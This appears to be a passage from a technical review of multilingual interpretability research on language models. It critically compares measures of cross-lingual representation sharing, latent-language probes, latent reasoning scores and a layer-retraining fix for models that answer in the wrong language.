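- **Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC)** checks, coordinate by coordinate, whether values rise and fall together across translated sentences.
- **Mixture dominance** is the share of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own.
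- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** checks whether sentences that are similar to each other in one language are also similar in another.

Mixture dominance uses Shani and Basirat's probe, but a high value means that the languages overlap. A layer with a high value would tend to have *low* dominance as Bayazit and colleagues use the term.

ILO combines two quantities for each language. One, $B$, is the share of its tokens that have at least three other languages among their five neighbours. The other, $R$, is the share of the other languages that appear next to any of its tokens. The score is their harmonic mean:

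$$\text{ILO} = \frac{2BR}{B + R}$$

With 10,000 tokens per language, $R$ is close to 1, so an ILO of 0.44 would mean that about 28% of tokens have such mixed neighbours.

| Measure | Correlation with transfer, 21 models | Without the OPT models | Within families, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Mixture dominance | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

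The correlations compare rankings, so a correlation of 1 would mean that a measure puts the models in exactly the same order as the transfer score. OPT is a family trained mainly on English, and leaving it out removes an easy contrast. The last column shows whether a measure also predicts transfer among models of the same family, and only ILO does. ANC mostly picks up differences between families, which could have other causes, such as training data.

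Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO for this reason but do not regard it as a validated measure of sharing. Transfer also depends on other things, including how much text in the target language a model was trained on. The 21 models are closer to five independent cases, since models in one family have much in common.

XGLM-7.5B is also a clear exception in their tables. It has the lowest ILO in its family (0.24) but the highest transfer score (0.60 by the published task results), while BLOOM-560M has almost the same ILO (0.25) and a transfer score of 0.44. Training on the English tasks raised XGLM-7.5B's ILO by between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the task, so the base model's score may not reflect sharing that a little training reveals.

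### Anisotropy and the discarded directions

Mixture dominance fails badly on XGLM-4.5B, a smaller member of the same family. The model was trained on 30 languages and transfers well, yet its mixture dominance is no higher than OPT's.

| Model | Mixture dominance | ILO | Transfer | Directions kept by PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
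| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 2 |

The last column explains the pattern. Holmström and colleagues attribute the failure to anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to cluster in a narrow cone. In all 21 models, two randomly chosen hidden states from the middle layers had an average cosine similarity above 0.85, and in some layers above 0.99. But a narrow cone alone doesn't cause the failure, since OPT-6.7B also reaches 0.99 and doesn't fail. A related property does. In BLOOM (from 1.1 billion parameters up), Qwen3 and SmolLM3, nearly all the variation between hidden states lies in two directions, so a rule that keeps 98% of the variance discards everything else.

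PCA can discard differences between languages. Suppose that a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. Two have a variance of 10,000, and the rest have a variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3). The two high-variance coordinates account for just over 98% of the total variance, so PCA keeps only those. If one of the other coordinates is 3 higher for French text than for Chinese text, the languages are ten standard deviations apart on it. A classifier could use that coordinate to separate them perfectly, but the mixture probe would not detect the difference.

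Holmström and colleagues found this in real models. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten languages from different parts of the hidden state. In the layers with high mixture dominance, it performed at chance using only the directions that PCA had kept, but was 96–99% accurate using only the discarded ones. The high score therefore comes from fitting language clusters in a plane that contains no information about language, and doesn't show that the languages have merged.

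In the middle layers of every XGLM model except the smallest, PCA keeps over a thousand directions, and a classifier does about as well with them as with the whole hidden state. The Gaussians can then separate the languages, so nearly every token fits its own language's Gaussian best and mixture dominance is close to zero. Whether a model's mixture dominance is 0.03 or 0.90 depends largely on how its variance is distributed.

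This weakens Shani and Basirat's conclusion, because BLOOM-1.7B is one of the models in which PCA keeps only two directions at the layer with the most overlap. If their probe used the same two directions, no language, including English, could have stood out clearly, which would explain why the languages' scores were nearly equal, at about 0.11. The comparison is limited because the two studies used different sentences and languages. The doubt is weaker for mGPT, because Holmström and colleagues did not test it.

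Bayazit and colleagues also kept 98% of the variance, so the same concern applies to their results. The early drop in dominance in Llama 2 and Aya-23 looks like languages mixing, but could also mean that the variance is concentrated in a few directions in those layers. Counting the directions that PCA kept in each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

CKA scored all 21 models between 0.58 and 0.73, so it hardly distinguished OPT from models that share a great deal. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the direction that all hidden states have in common, but their version of CKA subtracts the average first, which removes a common offset. A more likely cause is that CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, whatever they represent.

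ILO uses the whole hidden state, and subtracting the average changed its peak value by at most 0.010 in any model. But subtracting the average doesn't remove the high-variance directions, which also strongly influence which states are nearest neighbours, so ILO may partly depend on them too.

### Shared layers that still encode the language

A layer can be highly shared across languages and still contain nearly complete information about the language of the text. SmolLM3 has the highest ILO of all 21 models, yet a classifier given the full hidden state identified the language with at least 96% accuracy in every layer of every model. Both can be true because a token's nearest neighbours depend mainly on large differences between states, while a classifier can use small, consistent differences.

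We should therefore expect separate clusters for Portuguese, Spanish and French, like those Martins and Dunn found, even in a model with a well-developed shared space.

The classifier results do not show how compactly the models store this information, because the discarded part of the state has hundreds or thousands of directions. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues hypothesise in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* that a small set of dimensions, the same from the middle layers to the last, governs the switch to the target language. If so, a method that ranks directions by variance could miss the few that matter most for the output language.

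### How suddenly sharing appears

Holmström and colleagues also tracked BLOOM and SmolLM3 during training and described the onset of sharing as abrupt. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, mixture dominance in BLOOM-1.1B rose from 0.13 to 0.79, and ILO also increased. BLOOM-560M never made this transition. Its small size alone can't be the reason, because Qwen3-0.6B is about as small and has a mixture dominance of 0.92.

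The evidence for an abrupt change is weak. There was no checkpoint between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so the rise could have been gradual. Mixture dominance can also jump simply because the variance collapses into two directions. ILO rose more gradually, according to the paper's appendix.

SmolLM3 already had a mixture dominance of 0.81 at its earliest available checkpoint, after 40,000 of about 4.7 million steps. Late training on reasoning extended the zone of high values from 22 to 30 layers. This measurement also relies on mixture dominance, so the extension may reflect the collapse of variance spreading to more layers rather than more sharing.

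Instruction tuning raised the smallest BLOOM model's mixture dominance from 0.21 to 0.84, but its ILO only from 0.25 to 0.37. In Qwen3 and SmolLM3, it changed neither measure by more than about 0.03. Bayazit and colleagues also found that tuning had a small effect in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters or slightly more. These results suggest that tuning matters mainly when a model's shared space is still weak.

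### Reporting a latent language

A claim about a model's latent language should name the method used to identify it. It should also specify the layers, token positions, kind of prompt and candidate languages, since Bayazit and colleagues' results change with several of these. Reports should give the chance level with each score, or a reader may take 0.1 for a weak effect when it means that the probe could not tell nine languages apart. For a tuned lens or a mixture probe, the texts used to fit it also matter.

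Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting geometric measures with at least the average cosine similarity between random hidden states and the number of directions that contain most of the variance. With these figures, a reader could have seen that a mixture dominance of 0.90 in Qwen3-8B came from a two-dimensional plane.

For Llama 2, a claim that meets these standards might be that, from about the middle of the network until the last few layers, the logit lens gives the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one at the last position of single-word translation prompts. A tuned lens that returned Chinese for the same states would not refute this, because it would show only that the output language was already predictable. To claim that the model *uses* the English word, researchers would need to intervene on the word itself.

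## Whether the internal language affects performance and written reasoning

If a model works internally in English, its accuracy should be higher in languages that produce hidden states similar to those for English. Accuracy should fall when something disturbs the model's English, or when a question is about another culture. Forcing the model to write its reasoning in another language might also hurt its performance. Researchers have tested most of these predictions and some hold, but the rival accounts often predict the same results.

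### Pushing a model out of its usual language

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested the hypothesis that a model performs best when it keeps to one latent language. To disrupt that language, the researchers inserted passages before the questions. Each passage described the culture and history of Japan, China or the United States in that country's language and told the model to behave like someone from there. The passages took up 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input length.

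The main models were three small ones, LLM-jp-3 1.8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. One task was to translate single words between English and Japanese or Chinese. The other was to answer geography and culture questions with one word, such as a country's capital or national dish. GPT-4o wrote the questions, 2,000 for each setting, and the researchers kept only those that it answered the same way when asked again.

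To measure consistency, they applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers and identified the language of the decoded tokens. Each candidate language $v$ gets a score:

$$\text{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_l \left(P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v}\right) \text{KL}_{l,l+1}\, \mathbf{1}\left[v^*_{l+1} \neq v\right]}{\sum_l \left(P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v}\right) \mathbf{1}\left[v^*_{l+1} \neq v\right]}$$

Here $P_{l,v}$ is the probability of language $v$ at layer $l$, and $v^*_{l+1}$ is the most likely language at the next layer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the lens's predictions change between the two layers. The sums include only steps into a layer where another language is more likely than $v$. The model's Latent Language Consistency (LLC) score is the lowest score of any language, and a low value is supposed to mean high consistency.

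If the hypothesis were right, accuracy and the LLC score would be negatively correlated. The correlation was often negative in LLM-jp-3, for example −0.97 for English questions after English passages, but in Gemma 3 it was +0.98 for the same setting. The paper concludes that a consistent latent language is not always necessary for good performance.

I would not put much weight on these correlations. Each has only five data points, one per passage length. In the Gemma example, the LLC score was 0.02 at all five lengths, so the correlation depends on differences too small to appear in the published figures. The score is also a questionable measure of consistency. It averages over the steps into other languages without counting them, so a model that switches abruptly out of English once can score worse than one that uses other languages in half its layers but changes gradually.

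The results for LLM-jp-3 on English questions are easier to interpret:

| Language of the passage | Latent language as the passage grows | Accuracy at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japanese up to 40%, then English | 15%, 11%, 10%, 15%, 13% |
| English | English throughout | 22%, 20%, 20%, 18%, 17% |
| Chinese | Japanese at 20%, then English | 10%, 10%, 9%, 10%, 12% |

After a Chinese passage, the latent language shifted from Japanese to English but accuracy hardly changed, which supports the paper's conclusion. Accuracy was highest when the latent language was English throughout, but then the passage was also in the same language as the question, which could by itself have raised accuracy.

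According to the paper, models adapt their representations to the target language near the final layers, so what happens earlier matters less. This fits the school-year example, where Llama 2's middle layers favoured September but the model still answered April. However, the experimenters did not test this explanation by intervening on the final layers.

Several settings could not have shown an effect in either direction. Qwen2.5 answered almost none of the Japanese or Chinese culture questions correctly, even without much inserted text. Because the model comes from a Chinese developer, this suggests a problem with the answer format or scoring. Longer inserted passages also make a prompt harder, whatever language they are in. The accuracies are not broken down by the country each question is about, so they cannot show whether a model that works in English does worse on Japanese facts than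 on American ones.

### Closeness to English, language by language

Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, tested whether similarity to English predicts accuracy. They took English sentences and their translations and measured the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in English. The alignment score at a given layer is the share of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other, in both directions:

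$$\mu = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij}, c_{ji}\}\right]$$

With 100 sentences, a random pair would pass about 0.5% of the time. The comparison with wrong translations corrects for anisotropy. In Gemma 1 7B, raw cosine similarity between translations correlated at 0.77 with accuracy on a reading test, while the alignment score correlated at 0.93.

Kargaran and colleagues averaged the alignment score over layers and compared it with accuracy on three multiple-choice tests in nine English-centric models. The average correlation across languages was 0.93 when they used sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of human-checked translations, and 0.88 when they used Bible verses. Alignment also helps explain differences between models. Gemma 1 7B and Mistral 0.3 7B had similar accuracy on the reading test in English (85% and 84%), but Mistral had a lower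 alignment score (0.26 against 0.38) and was less accurate in other languages (45% against 56%).

Llama 2 7B had an average alignment score of only 0.09, and its accuracy on the same reading test in other languages was 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. So a model can show English words in its middle layers for common nouns in major languages and still fail to match most sentences across 116 languages with their English translations.

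Kargaran and colleagues base their method on the assumption that these models use English as a pivot, but the high correlation does not confirm it. A language with more training text will probably have both better representations and better answers, even if the model does not use English as a pivot. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can be equally high whether representations of French sentences move towards the English ones or both move towards a shared representation.

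A simple example shows how English could be the best reference language without being a pivot. Suppose that every language represents a concept as the same vector of length 1 plus an error of its own, with all errors at right angles to the concept and to one another. The error has length 0.2 in English, 0.5 in German and Spanish, and 2 in Swahili. The cosine similarity between two languages with errors $a$ and $b$ is then

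$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + a^2)(1 + b^2)}}$$

| | Similarity to English | Similarity to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.44 | 0.40 |

German is twice as similar as Swahili to both English and Spanish. The figures for English are higher only because the model has learned it best. If accuracy depended on the size of the error, similarity to Spanish would predict it just as well. Repeating the MEXA analysis with Spanish or Chinese as the reference, which the formula allows, would test this. Holmström and colleagues' measure of interlingual overlap, which gives English no special role, also correlated strongly with how well models transfer skills between languages.

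### Closeness to English, question by question

Comparing individual questions within one language removes some of these problems, because the amount of training text in that language is the same for every question. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, made this comparison for 24 languages in Llama 3.1 8B, its instruction-tuned version and Aya-23 8B. Among questions that a model answered correctly in English, they tested whether those it also got right in another language, such as French, had better-aligned hidden states than those it got wrong.

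Their measure is the Discriminative Alignment Index, or DALI. Their example question has the premise "I am a cat" and the possible endings "Meow!" and "Woof!". It counts as aligned if each English combination of premise and ending is closer to its French translation than to the French version with the other ending. A stricter variant also requires the translations to be closer to each other than "I am a cat. Meow!" is to "I am a cat. Woof!". This variant resembles the strong alignment that Hämmerl and colleagues describe, and it is hard to meet when hidden states contain a language-specific component.

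Wrong answers were associated with lower alignment in the middle layers. To test whether poor alignment was the cause, Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching on Llama 3.1. They took questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in French, and copied the hidden state at the last or second-to-last position from the English run into the French run. Patching at certain middle layers often corrected the French answer.

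To test whether the patch worked only by carrying the answer letter, say "B", the experimenters patched in a state from an unrelated English question whose answer was also "B". This worked less well than the state from the matching question, so the matching patch must have carried something about the question itself.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but it does not show that English in particular matters. The English run had already succeeded, so its hidden state may have contained the model's choice of "Meow!", which the control would not remove. A hidden state from a successful Spanish run might have repaired the French answer just as well. It should if the model uses a shared concept space, whereas the English state should help more if the model works in English. Ravisankar and colleagues used English as the reference in all their analyses, so they did not test this.

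### Answers that form before the reasoning is complete

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but they sometimes can give the right answer before the steps are finished. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 11 languages. They tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The problems came from MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, and from translated exams of AIME, a much harder American competition.

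The model first wrote its full reasoning in the language of the problem. The experimenters then kept only the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its sentences and made it give a number immediately. Let $a(r)$ be the accuracy when a fraction $r$ of the reasoning remains, and $g(r)$ the share of those correct answers that already appear in the remaining text. The latent reasoning score is

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\left(1 - g(r)\right)dr$$

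The score is high when the model often reaches the correct answer before writing it down. The largest model solved about 20% of the MGSM problems with no written reasoning in languages such as English, French and Chinese. The table gives its results for six of the languages. Average accuracy is the area under $a(r)$, and the last column is the score divided by average accuracy.

| Language | Average accuracy | LRS | Share of correct answers not yet written |
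|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| Spanish | 0.69 | 0.52 | 75% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is weaker in languages with little training text, and that the model relies more on written reasoning in Swahili. The last column does not support the second conclusion. When the model was right in Swahili, it usually had not yet written the answer in its reasoning, and this was true at least as often as in English. The low Swahili score mainly reflects lower overall accuracy.

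The score also depends on when a model writes its answer. Nemotron-32B, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, was more accurate in English (0.88) but had an LRS of only 0.11, because it tends to write the answer early and then continue reasoning. On AIME, no language had an LRS above 0.06 in any model, which suggests that harder problems require the written steps.

Some early answers may come from memory. Liu and colleagues changed one number in each problem that the models had solved without written reasoning. In about 30% of cases, at least one of ten attempts still gave the old answer, although it remained correct for around a tenth of the edited problems. They infer that the models mostly recompute, but the test did not measure accuracy on the edited problems, so the models may not have repeated the old answer but still failed to find the new one. The models did usually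 solve paraphrased problems, which is better evidence against recall of exact wording.

The researchers used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer at each layer, and the curves were very similar across languages. This suggests that the layers contribute to the answer in much the same way whatever the language. But it is little evidence of whether the models work internally in English, because the answers are numerals and look the same in all 11 languages. A model that works in English and one with a language-agnostic space could both produce these curves.

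The case for an English-centred pathway depends on a comparison of hidden states. States from languages with plenty of training text, such as German and Chinese, were more similar to the corresponding English states than those from Swahili or Telugu were. German states were similar to English ones even when the answer was wrong, so the similarity did not simply come from reaching the same answer. Thai states were more similar to English ones for correctly solved problems.

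This pattern also appears in the invented example above, where no computation runs through English. Liu and colleagues compared similarity to English with the average similarity to other languages, but for German that average includes Swahili and Telugu, which lower it. A comparison with Spanish or French alone would have been fairer. They also used raw cosine similarity, which Kargaran and colleagues found less reliable.

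### Choosing the language of written reasoning

In these experiments, the researchers set the language of the written reasoning with a translated opening phrase. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that controlling this language can lower accuracy. A user who wants to read the reasoning in Thai may get worse answers than one who lets the model choose the language. Accuracy may not always drop, though, since *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) points to evidence that models sometimes reason better in the original language than after translating the question into English.

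Either kind of concept space could explain why a model performs worse when it writes its reasoning in Thai. A model that works in English would have to translate every step into Thai and then read it back. A model with language-agnostic concepts that was trained on few worked solutions in Thai would write poorer steps, and the errors would accumulate because each step becomes part of the input for the next.

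Reasoning in a language other than English can make a model's answers to open-ended questions more varied. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* describes experiments that kept the questions and answers in English and changed only the language of the reasoning. Four models answered 100 questions 15 times in each of 15 reasoning languages, and a classifier grouped answers that were essentially the same. Qwen3-8B produced about 4.3 different answers per question when reasoning in English, compared with an average of 5.4 for the other languages and 6.2 for Hebrew. Quality ratings fell by about one point out of 100 for Qwen3-8B, but by more than six for a DeepSeek model reasoning in Hebrew. Mixing several reasoning languages across the 15 attempts increased variety further.

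The researchers also averaged the hidden states over each reasoning text and found that the languages formed separate regions at every layer they examined. Reasoning in languages farther from English tended to produce more varied answers, which the researchers interpret as a benefit of sampling outside the region dominated by English.

Separate regions are expected when the texts are in different languages. Like the sentence averages of Martins and Dunn, they reveal little about how the model represents an individual concept. The extra variety doesn't require concepts that differ between languages either. A model may be less certain how to continue in Hebrew than in English, which would make its attempts diverge more. Qwen3-8B, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, produced hardly more variety in Chinese than in English (about 4.4 answers). In both this study and the one on accuracy, the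 intervention changes the text the model reads as well as its computation, so neither can show whether the hidden states behind each written word pass through English.

### The right answer in the wrong language

Results about layers can be useful even if this question remains open. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) used them to correct models that solve a problem but answer in the wrong language. On non-English questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen3-32B answered 60.5% correctly when the instructions were in English, but it used the language of the question only 8% of the time. When the instructions were also in that language, it used the language 45% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 52%. The second case is the clearer failure, because replying in English to English instructions is not obviously a mistake.

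The logit lens showed mostly English in Qwen3-32B until about layer 55, after which the language of the question became more likely. Tamo and colleagues therefore retrained only the last two layers, which contain about 5% of the parameters. They used business questions in five languages, each with reasoning in the same language, and then tested the model on other subjects, on MGSM and on XQuAD, a reading test. The table shows the share of answers in the right language, followed by the task score, both with English instructions.

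| Test | Before | All layers retrained | Last two layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, other subjects | 8% / 61% | 100% / 79% | 100% / 74% | 98% / 2% |
| MGSM | 7% / 57% | 95% / 87% | 99% / 85% | 54% / 0% |
| XQuAD | 11% / 53% | 100% / 52% | 100% / 54% | 98% / 1% |

Retraining two layers worked nearly as well as retraining all of them. This is a promising fix for models that answer in the wrong language, and it takes little compute, but it cannot supply skills that a model lacks. When just the last layer of BLOOM-7.1B was retrained, the model always answered MGSM problems in the right language, but its accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 3.6%.

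The comparison with random layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy near zero suggests that this training broke the model. Gentler training of earlier layers might have worked. Tamo and colleagues froze the middle layers during the repair, so the same prompts were bound to produce the same hidden states there. They cite the unchanged similarity between languages in those layers as evidence that the repair left the model's reasoning intact, but accuracy on the tests is better evidence of this.

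The repair could succeed whether the model's last layers translate an English word or express a concept in the required language. Its success also doesn't show that the model chooses the language only at the end. In patching experiments on Llama 2 7B, information about the output language appeared at around layer 12. Qwen3-32B may also have this information early but fail to use it, in which case the retrained layers only needed to learn to use it.
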